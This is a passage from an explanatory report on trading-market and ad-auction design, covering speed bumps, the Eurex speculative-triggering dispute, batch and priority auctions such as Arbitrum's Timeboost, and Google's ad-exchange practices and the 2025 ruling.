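The shift in HFT presence is consistent with fast traders leaving Eurex for the exchange without a delay. If they did, the delay reduced their advantage on Eurex but did not remove them from the market. A program that can no longer profit on one exchange may need only a connection to another to keep profiting.

The improvement on Euronext is harder to explain. A theoretical model by Michael Brolley and David Cimon predicts wider spreads on an exchange without a delay, because traders with better information move there. Le Moign suggests that the newcomers instead increased competition on Euronext. Something else may have improved trading in French options during 2019, in which case Le Moign's estimates overstate the delay's effect.

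In options available only on Eurex, fast traders became less active, yet spreads did not narrow. This suggests that protection from sniping is not enough by itself to make market makers quote better prices. They may pass on the benefit only when they have rivals. Eurex likewise reports smaller improvements in products with less competition.

*Effect of Speed Bumps*, a study by the French markets regulator (AMF), uses transactions from the same two exchanges and the same year, so it does not test whether the result holds in other markets or over a longer period.

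Optiver's view of the delay changed as the results came in. The Trade's *Eurex's incoming options speed bump could disadvantage liquidity takers, HFT firm warns* reported that in August 2020 Optiver supported the scheme but warned that traders might lose control of their orders. A trader who could not cancel a waiting order might trade at a price it no longer wanted, while quote owners would get a free choice between trading and withdrawing. About three years after the launch, Optiver called the scheme a success and asked Eurex to extend it to fixed-income options. By then, Eurex had shortened the delay in DAX options from 1.5 milliseconds to 1 and had found no systematic misuse by quote owners. Optiver makes markets in options and benefits directly from the delay, but its earlier doubts make its support slightly more informative than Eurex's own.

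Few other exchanges have followed. ICE, a US exchange group, won approval in 2019 for a similar scheme in gold and silver contracts. The European stock exchange Aquis went further and for years barred firms from taking liquidity for their own accounts. In May 2026, the trade publication Global Trading reported that the Swiss exchange group SIX had abandoned an attempt to restrict HFT firms' access.

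### The triggering dispute at Eurex

Eurex has not slowed aggressive orders in its DAX futures, and firms there compete over much smaller time differences. Mosaic Finance, a trading firm in Paris, alleges that some rivals gained an unfair lead by sending corrupted messages to the exchange.

The dispute concerns speculative triggering, in which a firm starts sending an order before it has received the price data that would justify the trade. The firm completes the order if the data are favorable and abandons it otherwise. *Insights into trading system dynamics*, from Eurex's parent company Deutsche Börse, explains that this can work because some network equipment begins to forward a message before all of it has arrived, so an early start can reserve a place ahead of other firms.

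This gave firms a reason to send many messages they never intended to use, and these put a heavy load on the trading system. Eurex allowed the practice to continue, but in July 2020 it gave firms a separate address for abandoned messages, which the network discards before they reach the trading system. Eurex had postponed this step because of the market turmoil that March, according to its *Framework to confine Speculative Triggering* (2020).

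Mosaic alleges that some firms later went much further, sending millions of malformed fragments every second, according to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by "corrupted" messages as HFT dispute escalates*. Eurex limits each connection to 30,000 messages a second, but it did not count fragments toward that limit. Mosaic claims that the technique gives its users a lead of 3.2 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), in which light travels about a meter. The median winning margin in the London races of 2015 was about 14,000 times as long.

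A lead this small matters only when the leading firms are almost exactly equal in speed. Mosaic tried the technique in ten trading sessions in April and May 2024 and says its orders arrived first 28% of the time, up from 7%. A firm that wins 7% of races does about as well as one of 14 equally fast firms, and a firm that wins 28% does about as well as one of three or four. As with the faster link in the sniping model, the gain would disappear if every firm adopted the technique.

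Mosaic used its test results to estimate that about €75 million a year is at stake. Global Trading describes this both as Mosaic's own revenue shortfall and as a loss to market participants, so it is unclear whose loss it is. According to the research firm Celent, Mosaic claims that €75 million to €100 million a year has been taken from firms that behaved properly since 2022. Mosaic has also suggested that Eurex profits, because the technique requires about three times the usual number of connections and each costs €72,000 a year.

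Eurex denies the allegations. It says it permits what it calls advanced speculative triggering, that firms using it stay within the rules, and that its monitoring has found no abuse. It also says the practice accounts for only a small part of trading.

No court has ruled on who is right. Mosaic tried to force Eurex's supervisor, an authority of the German state of Hesse, to intervene. In December 2024, the administrative court in Wiesbaden decided that Mosaic had no standing, because German law requires the authority to act only in the public interest. Mosaic complained to the European Securities and Markets Authority in February 2025. In January 2026, it accused the Hesse authority of failing to supervise Eurex.

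From April 20, 2026, Eurex's limits cover every packet its equipment detects, including patterns the old count missed. The limits are still 30,000 a second and 600,000 a minute for each connection. *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*, published by Global Trading in December 2025, reports that market participants described the change as effectively a ban. Eurex replied that it was a routine improvement to its monitoring and did not prohibit advanced speculative triggering. By then, Mosaic was putting the possible lead at up to 6.4 nanoseconds.

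Mosaic says it lost races to firms that broke the rules and nearly became insolvent as a result, which resembles Hendrycks's example of a law-abiding agent losing to a less scrupulous one. If that is true, restraint seriously harmed a firm within a few years. However, the evidence comes mostly from one side of a dispute, and Mosaic was as interested in profit as its rivals were. Even on Mosaic's account, the advantage would have come from using a contested technique, not from having an aim with no stopping point. Eurex's new count may also remove the advantage without changing what any of the firms want.

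### Bans and message limits elsewhere

Global Trading reported in January 2026 that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had adopted a tougher position on corrupted messages than Eurex, and in February that Cboe had joined NYSE and the Hong Kong exchange, HKEX, in clarifying a ban on them.

Cboe's version, Rule 8.23, would apply to its main options exchange. *SEC Hits Pause on Cboe's New Disruptive Trading Rule*, an analysis by the US law firm Katten, describes 11 practices that Cboe considers improper. One is deliberately sending incomplete, corrupted or malformed data. Another is trying to reduce latency by repeatedly sending messages that cannot lead to a trade. The rule also covers orders that a trader intends to cancel before anyone can accept them, and "excessive" use of immediate-or-cancel orders, the type most snipers in London used.

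Cboe filed the rule in January 2026 under a procedure for uncontroversial changes, arguing that the rule only wrote down what was already forbidden. Trading firms and their trade associations objected. Virtu called the rule a substantial change, and other critics said its wording was vague. The SEC suspended it on March 20 and opened it to public comment.

The objections were mostly to the rule's breadth, not to a ban on corrupted data. Firms worried, for example, that Cboe could punish immediate-or-cancel orders sent in good faith. In its reply, Cboe refused to define "excessive" more precisely but said it would consider requiring proof of intent for some message offenses. Katten's *Cboe Defends Proposed Disruptive Trading Rule in Response to Industry Pushback* warns that even if the SEC rejects the new rule, Cboe could still pursue much of the same conduct under its general rules on fair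 trading. In July, the SEC extended its deadline for a decision to September 30, according to its *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Designation of a Longer Period* (2026).

Exchanges can also charge for heavy message traffic instead of forbidding it. Under German law on high-frequency trading, Eurex sets each participant a transaction limit and charges a fee for exceeding it. According to Eurex's *Excessive System Usage Fee*, the limits have varied with volatility since December 2023, so that firms can update their quotes more often when prices move quickly. In December 2025, Eurex also began treating aggressive and passive volume separately in part of the calculation for stock-index and fixed-income futures. Passive firms can face message fees too, since a market maker may have to update thousands of quotes to make a few trades. A poorly designed fee could therefore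 harm the firms that a speed bump is meant to protect.

### What the repeal of Rule 611 could change

A wider reform in the US could affect how exchanges use delays. Rule 611, which dates from 2005, generally prevents a venue from trading a share at a worse price than the best automated quote on another exchange. When the SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016, it decided that the rule could still protect a quote subject to a very short delay. SEC staff put the limit at less than a millisecond. IEX's delay of 350 microseconds was well within that limit, but the 4-millisecond delay Cboe wanted for EDGA far exceeded it.

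The SEC proposed repealing the rule on June 11, 2026. Jamie Selway, its head of trading regulation, said in October that the repeal would probably happen in the first quarter of 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*). The SEC expects about four brokers to disconnect from each of five small exchanges, which would together lose about $6.2 million a year in revenue. It doesn't expect any exchange to close, but it expects small and new ones to find it harder to gain market share.

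Repeal could encourage or discourage speed bumps. An exchange would no longer lose the protection of its quotes by choosing a delay longer than a millisecond, though it would still need the SEC's approval for the delay. But brokers would have less reason to connect to a small exchange, so one that protected passive orders with a delay might struggle to attract enough aggressive orders to trade against them.

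## Batch auctions and auctions for priority

Speed bumps give quote owners a head start, but the first order through the delay still gets the trade. Two other designs change how an exchange decides who comes first. A frequent batch auction treats all orders that arrive within a short interval as simultaneous, so fast firms have to compete on price instead of speed. A priority auction sells a head start to the highest bidder. Batch auctions did well in laboratory experiments, but the evidence from stock exchanges is mixed and few exchanges use them. The best-studied priority auction, on a blockchain network called Arbitrum, seems to have reduced wasteful racing, but three firms won nearly all of its rounds.

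### How a batch clears

The exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, without showing them to anyone. When the interval ends, it adds up how many shares buyers would buy and sellers would sell at each price. It then picks the price at which the most shares can trade, and everyone who trades gets that price. Unfilled orders stay for the next batch unless their owners cancel them. Here is an invented batch with three buyers (P, Q and R) and three sellers (A, B and C):

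| Price | Buy order with this limit | Sell order with this limit | Shares buyers would buy | Shares sellers would sell | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | P, 150 | – | 150 | 400 | 150 |
| 102 | – | C, 200 | 150 | 400 | 150 |
| 101 | Q, 100 | B, 100 | 250 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 | – | – | 250 | 100 | 100 |
| 99 | R, 100 | A, 100 | 350 | 100 | 100 |

All trades happen at 101, although P would have paid 103 and A would have accepted 99. P bid more than Q, so P gets all 150 shares it wanted and Q gets the remaining 50. If another buyer had also bid 101 for 100 shares in the same interval, that buyer and Q would have received 25 each, whichever order came first.

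Budish's lecture slides, *Viewpoint* (2023), give two reasons why speed is worth so little in this design. The first is that most news arrives early enough for everyone to react before the interval ends. Speed matters only when news arrives so late that a fast firm can react in time and a slow one can't. A lead of 46 microseconds, the median winning margin in the London races, can decide every race in a continuous order book, but with a tenth-of-a-second interval it matters for about one piece of news in 2,200.

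The second reason is that snipers have to compete on price. Suppose A is offering 100 shares at 101 when late news makes them worth 104, and A can't cancel in time. In a continuous book, the first sniper pays 101 and makes 3 per share. In a batch auction, two fast snipers competing for the shares must each bid close to 104, or the other can win with a slightly higher bid. Because the whole batch trades at one price, A receives nearly 104 and loses almost nothing. This protection requires at least two fast firms, since a lone sniper could bid 101 and keep the full profit.

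### Evidence from the laboratory, Taiwan and Europe

Aldrich and López Vargas (2019), in *Experiments in high-frequency trading*, compared batch auctions with continuous trading in a laboratory market where traders could pay for a faster link to the exchange. In batch auctions, traders spent less on speed and did less predatory trading. Transaction costs were lower, spreads were steadier, and temporary shocks disturbed the market much less. This counts against premise 5 of the selection argument, that market rules cannot remove the advantage of aggressive programs. But the traders had only one exchange, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have taken their orders elsewhere.

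Between 2010 and 2014, Taiwan's stock exchange shortened the time between its batch auctions from 25 seconds to 5, and in March 2020 it switched to continuous trading. According to Aldridge's summary of a study by Lee and colleagues (2026), liquidity improved after the switch for small and medium-sized companies, and their prices became more efficient. Efficiency barely changed for the largest companies. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors lost more in smaller stocks.

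The Taiwanese results are evidence against long batches. The 5-second interval was 50 times as long as the one Budish, Cramton and Shim suggested, and a lot of news can arrive in that time. The switch also came during the market turmoil at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which makes before-and-after comparisons less reliable. The finding about faster traders fits the case for batches, because it suggests that batching had limited their advantage.

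European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, and these auctions grew after the European Union capped trading in dark pools. The European Securities and Markets Authority found that 99.9% of the orders in them took their price from a reference set elsewhere, and that about 80% traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. Because continuous exchanges still set the prices, sniping could carry on there as before, so the periodic auctions are not a large-scale test of batching.

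### Objections and replies

Aldridge's main objection is that batches slow price discovery, the process by which new information gets into prices. No trade can happen between auctions, so news that arrives just after one can't affect prices until the next. A model by Songzi Du and Haoxiang Zhu implies that when news arrives at random times, the best trading frequency is far higher than the frequency of news. In Aldridge's own model, where waiting makes traders worse off, traders on an ordinary exchange are 52% better off in total than traders in a batch auction. That model compares what traders know and the order in which the market serves them, but it leaves out sniping, and preventing sniping is the main benefit of batches.

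With an auction every tenth of a second, the average order waits 50 milliseconds, which hardly matters to a pension fund. A much shorter interval would bring back some of the race for speed. At one millisecond, a 46-microsecond advantage would matter for about one piece of news in 22.

A fast firm might also game the end of a batch by waiting until the last few microseconds to submit its order, so that it can use newer information than anyone else. This helps only if news arrives in that window, and an exchange could make this tactic harder by ending each batch at a random moment. Bluffing is also difficult, because rivals can't see a false order before the batch clears and so can't react to it.

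A third worry is that orders will move to other exchanges, as fast trading seems to have done when Eurex delayed aggressive orders. In the model by Budish, Lee and Shim, investors' orders move the other way, because market makers who don't fear snipers can quote narrower spreads and investors who can easily compare exchanges trade where spreads are narrowest. IEX's small market share is a reason to doubt that this happens quickly, though IEX uses a delay and protects only certain orders. The model also relies on US rules that make it easy to trade across exchanges, and the repeal of Rule 611 could make it harder.

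### Why exchanges keep the race

Budish, Lee and Shim explain why exchanges might not adopt batch auctions even if batches would attract investors. US stock exchanges compete so hard on trading fees that they earn very little from trades themselves. But according to Budish, they earn more than $1 billion a year from speed technology, such as fast data feeds and server space beside their own machines, and this income depends on the race for speed.

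In the model, the first exchange to adopt batch auctions gains market share and makes a profit. If its rivals then copy it, batch auctions take over the market, but competition pushes trading fees to zero and traders no longer need to buy speed. Suppose each exchange earns 10 a year from selling speed, and the first to switch would earn a total of 30 before its rivals copied it and nothing afterwards. If it kept the old system instead, it would earn 30 in three years and continue to earn 10 a year after that. An exchange that expects rivals to copy it may therefore never switch.

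This is one possible outcome of the model, which doesn't rule out an exchange switching anyway. Budish thinks a mandate would certainly work and a smaller push from regulators might be enough. But the politics are difficult because sniping costs each investor very little, while the few firms that profit from it have a lot to lose.

The model matters for the selection argument because it covers competition among exchanges as well as among traders. Competition can preserve a rule that rewards speed even when a rule that is better for investors is available and would attract them.

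### Selling a head start

A priority auction might be easier for exchanges to accept, since the exchange keeps the proceeds. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) studies one on Arbitrum, a network that executes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain more quickly and cheaply than Ethereum can. A single computer, the sequencer, decides the order of transactions, and until April 2025 it took them in order of arrival.

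Many transactions on Arbitrum are trades with automated pools of cryptocurrency, which set their prices by a formula. If the price of ether (Ethereum's currency) jumps on Binance, a pool keeps its old price until someone trades with it, like a market maker that can't cancel a stale quote. The first trader to notice makes a profit.

Random network delays make it hard to win these races with a slightly faster connection. Traders instead sent many copies of the same transaction, hoping one would arrive first. The failed copies cost them fees and stayed on the public record, so researchers can count them.

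Arbitrum's auction, Timeboost, began on April 17, 2025. Each round sells priority for one minute, during which the winner's transactions go straight into the sequence while everyone else's wait 200 milliseconds. Bidders submit secret bids in the first 45 seconds of the previous minute, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. A sole bidder pays the minimum price, which started at 0.001 ether, or about $3.

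Unlike Eurex's delay, which protects a quote's owner from snipers, Arbitrum's delay protects one sniper from the others. The pools still lose money on stale prices, and part of that money now goes to the organization that runs Arbitrum.

### Why racing should fall

In Capponi and Zhu's model, *N* equal traders compete for an opportunity worth *V*. A trader's chance of winning is its share of everyone's spending on the race. When each extra unit of effort costs the same, total spending comes to

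*V* × (*N* − 1)/*N*.

With five traders and an opportunity worth 100, each spends 16, so together they spend 80. Each wins a fifth of the time and keeps 4 on average.

If the traders first bid for a head start, those that lose the auction have less reason to spend on the race, because their effort is less likely to succeed. The winner spends a little more than before. The table, calculated from the model's equations, shows the results for a head start that cuts each loser's chance of winning to about 35% of what the same spending would otherwise give it.

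| | Race only | Auction, then race |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending on the race | 80 | 32 |
| Winner's spending on the race | – | 21 |
| Each loser's spending on the race | – | 3 |
| Payment for the head start | – | 67 |
| Left for all five traders | 20 | 1 |

Racing falls by more than half, but the traders keep almost none of the savings because they spend them on winning the auction. A weaker firm is still under pressure because it now has to outbid its rivals.

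### What happened to spam and speed spending

To test the model, Capponi and Zhu counted bursts of identical transactions within two seconds. They compared Arbitrum with four other networks from two months before the launch to two months after. Relative to the other networks, repeated transactions on Arbitrum fell by about 0.7 standard deviations, and the platform's revenue from failed copies and auction payments rose by about the same amount. A comparison using only Arbitrum's data implies that repeated transactions fell by 36% to 44%, depending on which other factors they adjusted for.

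The change is in the direction the model predicts, but only one network adopted the auction, so some other change on Arbitrum that spring could have affected the results. Capponi and Zhu also use duplicates as a stand-in for effort. They didn't measure spending on hardware or connections, so a large fall in duplicates doesn't prove that firms spent less on them.

Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, are more critical. They analyzed all 48.5 million transactions that used the head start up to April 2026 and found that 30% failed. They conclude that spam had moved into the fast lane. Yet in their data, the failure rate across the whole network fell from 13.8% before the launch to 12.6% after it. The auction probably reduced spam overall while creating a new source of it.

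### Who won the auctions

Messias and Ferreira Torres counted 494,608 auctions in the first year. The typical auction had only two bids. Two trading firms, Selini Capital and Wintermute, and a reseller called Kairos won 99.74% of the auctions. Wins were less concentrated in the London races, where the top six firms won 82%. But they don't report how concentrated racing on Arbitrum was before the auction, so the auction may not have caused the concentration.

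Traders could still profit without the head start. After the launch, 64% of the trades that exploited price gaps between Arbitrum and outside exchanges went through the ordinary queue, and these trades earned about 42% of the estimated profit. Selini and Wintermute made some of them themselves, so the figures aren't evidence that smaller firms survived.

Bidding was also much less aggressive than in the model, where the traders keep almost nothing. In *TimeBoost*, Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) estimated profits for August 2025 by valuing each trade at Binance prices five seconds later. Selini and Wintermute made about $1.07 million from the fast lane and paid $579,000 for it, which is 54% of that total, or 27% of what they made on their profitable trades alone. The lead author works for the company that developed Arbitrum, but these figures don't make the auction look good,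 since it is supposed to capture most of this money.

Firms also had trouble predicting what a given minute would be worth, though they could tell busy hours from quiet ones. In *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution*, Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues (2026) found a rank correlation between bids and profits of 0.80 by the hour. By the minute, it was 0.45 for Wintermute and 0.34 for Selini.

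### The reseller

Kairos buys the head start for a minute and resells it one transaction at a time. It had few customers until it offered a service for trading against outside exchanges. On February 12, 2026, Selini and Wintermute largely stopped competing in the auction and began using Kairos. For the next six days, Kairos won 99.6% of the rounds, usually at close to the minimum price.

An unidentified bidder, whose address begins with the digits of pi, then spent most of a day bidding below Kairos's usual bid of 0.004 ether, at first by less than 1%. It won about 1% of the rounds it entered but set the price in 96% of them, so it could raise Kairos's costs while spending almost nothing.

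On February 18, Arbitrum raised the minimum price from 0.001 to 0.0075 ether. Over the next week, only 194 of about 10,000 rounds received a bid. Arbitrum restored the old minimum on February 25, and from then until the data end on March 12, Kairos won 78% of the rounds that received a bid. The price paid fell from 63% of the highest bid to 15% after the change, while estimated trading profits stayed about the same.

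The researchers found little sign that resale had brought in new traders or raised total profits. Both should have happened if resale had made the market more efficient by giving the head start to whoever could use it best. Weaker competition explains the pattern better, although they saw no evidence of an explicit agreement. An ad agency that bids for two competing clients weakens competition in the same way.

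### From speed to capital?

The auction weakens selection on speed, because a firm with the head start can be almost 200 milliseconds slower than its rivals and still go first. It is less clear whether capital has replaced speed. The average one-minute round cost about $14, so buying every round would have cost about $20,000 a day. That would exclude a hobbyist but is a small sum for an established trading firm.

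Financial reserves did matter among the resellers. Messias and Ferreira Torres report that Kairos usually paid much more for the head start than it collected from customers until it introduced the new service. A rival reseller, JetBuilder, gave up, while Kairos could afford months of losses and became the dominant bidder. Early profits would therefore have been a poor guide to which reseller would last.

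Trades between two exchanges on Arbitrum earned too little to pay for the head start, but trades between Arbitrum and outside exchanges such as Binance could cover it. A firm therefore needed cheap access to those outside exchanges as well as money for bids.

Selini and Wintermute stopped bidding aggressively but kept making the trades that the bids were for, which fits poorly with the claim that less aggressive programs lose out. Between early February and the weeks after February 25, Wintermute's median bid fell from 0.0075 to 0.0027 ether and Selini's from 0.0062 to 0.0021. Both firms went on trading through the fast lane, with similar estimated profits before Kairos's fees. Those fees are private, so the two firms may have kept more or less than before.

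## How ad auctions were redesigned

Few stock exchanges have replaced the order book, but sellers of online ads have twice changed how they set prices across most of the industry. Search engines dropped first-price auctions in the early 2000s, and display-ad exchanges adopted them in the late 2010s. Each time, programs had to bid differently to make a profit, and records from the second change show how long that took. Courts and regulators have since scrutinized Google, which runs a large ad exchange and owns programs that bid in it.

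### Bidding wars over search ads

Overture, an early search-ad company that Yahoo bought in 2003, ran a separate auction for each keyword. Higher bids got higher places on the page, and an advertiser paid its own bid for each click on its ad. Advertisers could change their bids at any time. Some used an autobidder, which raised the bid a cent at a time to reach the top place and cut it whenever a lower bid would keep the same place.

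*Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) explains why bids under these rules never settled. In its example, a click is worth $0.60 to advertiser A and $0.80 to advertiser B, and the minimum bid is $0.05. The table tracks the bids in one-cent steps.

| Step | A's bid | B's bid | Who is on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.05 | $0.06 | B |
| 2 | $0.07 | $0.06 | A |
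| 3 | $0.07 | $0.08 | B |
| … | … | … | They alternate |
| 54 | $0.59 | $0.58 | A |
| 55 | $0.59 | $0.60 | B |
| 56 | $0.05 | $0.60 | B |
| 57 | $0.05 | $0.06 | B |

At step 56, A would have to pay more than a click is worth to regain first place. It drops its bid to the five-cent minimum, which is enough to keep second place. B is now paying 60 cents for first place when it could hold it for six, so it lowers its bid too, and the cycle starts again.

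This auction rewarded programs that watched their rivals and reacted quickly. If B had bid its full value, it would have paid 80 cents for every click, whereas the top price during the cycle averaged about 33 cents. B also lost something by cycling, because it valued the top place more than A did but held it only about half the time. A lost very little by retreating, and neither advertiser drove the other out.

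Edelman and Ostrovsky had Overture's bids for 1,000 large keyword markets from June 2002 to June 2003, and they found this sawtooth pattern in most of them. To estimate what it cost Overture, they calculated the revenue from an auction that charges each advertiser for the clicks its presence takes away from the others. Advertisers in that auction have no reason to bid anything but their true value. It would have raised 7% to 9% more than Overture's auction for keywords with at least ten bidders, but about a third less across all keywords.

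They put more weight on the popular keywords, because the number of bidders on valuable keywords was growing. Their estimates are also on the low side, because they took each advertiser's highest bid of the week as its value, and the true value may have been higher. Even so, the evidence that cycling was widespread is much stronger than the evidence that it cost Overture money.

### What second-price rules changed in search

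In 2002, Google introduced the generalized second-price auction, in which each winner pays the next-highest bid, and Yahoo later adopted a similar rule. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz described this format as the basis of the most widely used search auctions. If A bids 60 cents, B now pays 60 cents for the top place whether it bids 61 cents or 80, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid toward A's.

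The new rule removed the gain from one kind of low bid, but an advertiser can still increase its profit with another. Suppose a third advertiser bids $0.20, the top place brings 100 clicks and the second brings 78. If B bids its full value of $0.80, it gets the top place, pays A's bid of $0.60 per click and makes $20. If B bids $0.50, it gets second place, pays $0.20 per click and makes $46.80.

Fast reactions also seem to have continued after the change. In March and April 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten keywords on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes. The median time an advertiser stayed on top was 14 minutes on each site. For the keyword "mesothelioma" on Yahoo, two websites replaced each other 14 times in under three hours. For "arthritis" on Google, one website usually held the top place for hours, and whenever a rival took that place, the website regained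 it by the next check. This looks like a fast program competing with a slow one or with a person. The researchers could see only the rankings, so they could not rule out technical causes.

Rankings for some keywords were stable. The travel company Travelocity held the top place for "car rent" on Yahoo throughout the period, while the leader for the same keyword on Google changed often. The payment rule alone therefore doesn't determine how much bidders compete for a place.

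### Why display ads moved to first price

Exchanges that sold display ads, such as the slot on the recipe site, originally used second-price auctions. In *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021) write that exchanges switched to first-price auctions because sellers saw how much money they were missing. The gap between the two highest bids sometimes reached 70%.

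Sellers first tried to close the gap with minimum prices, called floors. An ordinary, or hard, floor rejects any bid below it. A soft floor allows a lower bid to win, but the winner pays the full bid. With a soft floor of $3, a winner who bids $5 against a rival's $1 pays $3, while a winner who bids $2.50 pays $2.50. Some sellers adjusted floors in real time, and advertisers suspected these sellers of setting the floors after seeing the bids. A floor just below the highest bid turns a second-price auction into something close to a first-price one, and a program that bids the full value of the ad space to the advertiser then makes almost no profit. When sellers openly switched to first-price auctions, bidders at least knew which rule they faced.

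Header bidding gave sellers another reason to switch to first-price auctions. In header bidding, a publisher's page offers a slot to several exchanges at once and then compares their prices. Suppose one exchange receives bids of $5 and $1, and another receives $2 and $1.50. Under second-price rules, the first exchange offers the publisher $1 and the second offers $1.50, so the $2 bidder beats the $5 bidder. Under first-price rules, the exchanges offer $5 and $2, so the $5 bidder wins.

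By 2017, some publishers had begun to switch from second-price to first-price auctions. Google announced in March 2019 that its own auction would do the same, and it completed the change that September.

### How quickly bidders adjusted

Programs that had bid their full value now had to shade their bids, as the section on bidding programs describes. Goke and colleagues measured how long this took using daily prices from Xandr, a large ad exchange where groups of publishers switched on four different dates. They first estimated the price jump by comparing publishers that had switched with those that had not yet switched. A second, more complex method gave more weight to comparison publishers whose earlier prices had moved like those of the publishers that switched.

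| Date of switch | Publishers that switched | Average price per thousand, month before and month after | Initial jump, simple method | Jump in first week, weighted method | When the increase faded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 160, owned by a global company | $0.61, $0.85 | 73% | 43% | Not within ten weeks |
| September 2019 | 44, owned by a European media company | $4.71, $5.70 | 34% | 25% | After about nine or ten weeks |
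| April 2020 | 15, owned by a second European company | $3.07, $3.72 | 41% | 25% | After 30 days or 15 weeks, depending on the method |
| June 2020 | 1, owned by the first European company | $1.42, $2.55 | 63% | No clear jump | After about 30 days by the simple method |

Publishers had told the bidding platforms about the switch, and every bid request stated the type of auction, so programs only had to learn how to bid under the new rule. If they had all done this immediately, prices should have moved once and stayed at the new level. A jump that fades suggests that many programs at first shaded their bids too little or not at all, and then learned.

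Once bidders have adjusted, theory suggests first-price and second-price auctions can raise the same amount. Suppose two bidders have values that are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $6. Under second-price rules, the winner pays the lower value, which averages $2. Under first-price rules, each bidder's best bid is half its value. The higher value averages $4, so the winner again pays $2 on average. In several of Goke and colleagues' estimates, prices returned to about their old level, although real bidders don't meet the theory's conditions.

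The increase faded faster in the later switches, perhaps because programs had already learned to shade on other websites. However, the estimates for 2020 are imprecise. After the April switch, the price under the simple method rose again at two months and fell back at three, and the June switch involved only one publisher. For the September 2019 switch, some versions of the analysis showed prices rising again after ten weeks, which Goke and colleagues have no clear explanation for.

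Some of the adjustment in September 2019 may have come from buyers going elsewhere. The publishers that switched sold 43% fewer impressions in the following month and earned 31% less, even though the average price was higher. Sales at the comparison publishers rose by 23%. In the other three cases, the researchers found no such fall in volume after adjusting for earlier trends.

Other evidence suggests that learning could be slower. Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, compared bids for the same ad in the same place on the same page before and after a platform switched to first-price auctions. Bids fell, but not by enough given the competition each bidder faced. According to Goke and colleagues, an earlier version of the study covered one publisher in early 2019 and found that bids for about half the ads were still too high three months after the switch. Its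 data include individual bids, an advantage over the Xandr data, which contain only daily averages from many publishers.

In three of the four switches, prices rose less for advertisers that used Xandr's own bidding program than for other advertisers, which suggests that the program shaded its bids more. Among buyers from the global company, prices rose most for small bidders, less for large ones, and least for medium-sized ones.

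These records give the best available measure of how fast bidding programs adapt. Adaptation took several weeks in some cases and more than three months in others. Aggressive firms gained on passive ones much more slowly in the E-mini, where the ratio of aggressive to passive volume took about three years to double. But the bidding programs became less aggressive, meaning they bid lower, mostly because their owners or their own learning rules changed them. The price data show no sign that the bidders with the most modest aims were leaving.

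### Google's programs on both sides of the auction

Google owns software at every stage of a display-ad sale. Publishers offer their slots through its ad server, DFP. Its exchange, AdX, auctions those slots. Small advertisers bid through Google Ads, formerly AdWords, and large ones through DV360. In *United States v. Google*, the Department of Justice (2025) argued that this common control was the underlying problem because it gave Google the means and the incentive to favor its own exchange.

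In a lawsuit filed in 2020, Texas and other states alleged that Google used a program called Bernanke from 2013 to change its advertisers' bids before they reached AdX. Suppose two Google Ads clients bid $10 and $8, and the best outside bid is $5. Under second-price rules, the publisher should get $8. If Google withholds the $8 bid, the publisher gets only $5, but Google still charges the winner $8 and puts the $3 difference in a pool. If Google's best client bids $4 in the next auction and an outsider bids $5, Google can add money from the pool to its client's bid and win.

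The outside buyer loses the second auction even though it was willing to pay more than Google's client. The first half of the trick resembles what the agency does when it holds back one client's bid to help another. Google expected Bernanke to bring in $230 million in 2013, according to an internal document from the Texas case that The Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021. That figure is a forecast of Google's gain and doesn't measure how much share rival buyers lost. Google denied that the program was improper.

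A second program, Poirot, did the opposite. From 2017, DV360 used it to look for exchanges that charged more than a true second-price auction would, and then lowered its bids there. This practice, called bid shading, could save advertisers money, but it also moved spending toward AdX, which still used second-price rules. If a rival exchange lost sales because of Poirot, some of the loss would have been a reasonable response to its prices. We would need to know how much before blaming the rest on Google's dual role.

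### Last Look and the 2025 ruling

Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges. Google held 91% of the ad-server market, according to PPC Land (2026). Brinkema also ruled that Google had unlawfully tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX. The Department of Justice failed to prove a third monopoly, over advertiser ad networks.

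Search Engine Roundtable lists four practices that the judge found had illegally protected Google's position. Bernanke and Poirot are not among them.

| Practice | How it worked |
|---|---|
| First Look | AdX could buy an impression before rival exchanges had a chance to bid in real time |
| Last Look | AdX bidders could respond to the best price from header bidding |
| Dynamic Revenue Share | AdX cut its fee in auctions where this would help it win and raised it in others |
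| Unified Pricing Rules | Publishers could no longer set higher floors for Google than for other buyers |

The shoe shop from the opening section can show what a privilege like Last Look is worth. Bidding blind under first-price rules, it did best with a bid of $2, which won 40% of the auctions and earned an average of 80 cents. If it can see the best rival bid (anywhere from $0 to $5, as before) and go just above it, the shop wins whenever that bid is below its value of $4. It then wins 80% of the auctions and earns

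0.8 × ($4 − $2) = $1.60,

because the rival bids it beats average $2. Its share of auctions and its profit both double, although its aim, budget and valuation are the same as before. Anyone comparing the two sets of results without knowing the rules might conclude that the second program was more aggressive or better designed. Google gave up Last Look when it moved to first price in 2019.

### The remedies so far

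In September 2025, the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favoring its own exchange, AdX. It objected that Google's ad server gave AdX advance information about the rival bid it had to beat, and that Google's bidding programs mostly avoided other exchanges. The Commission's preliminary view was that Google would have to sell part of its ad business (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*).

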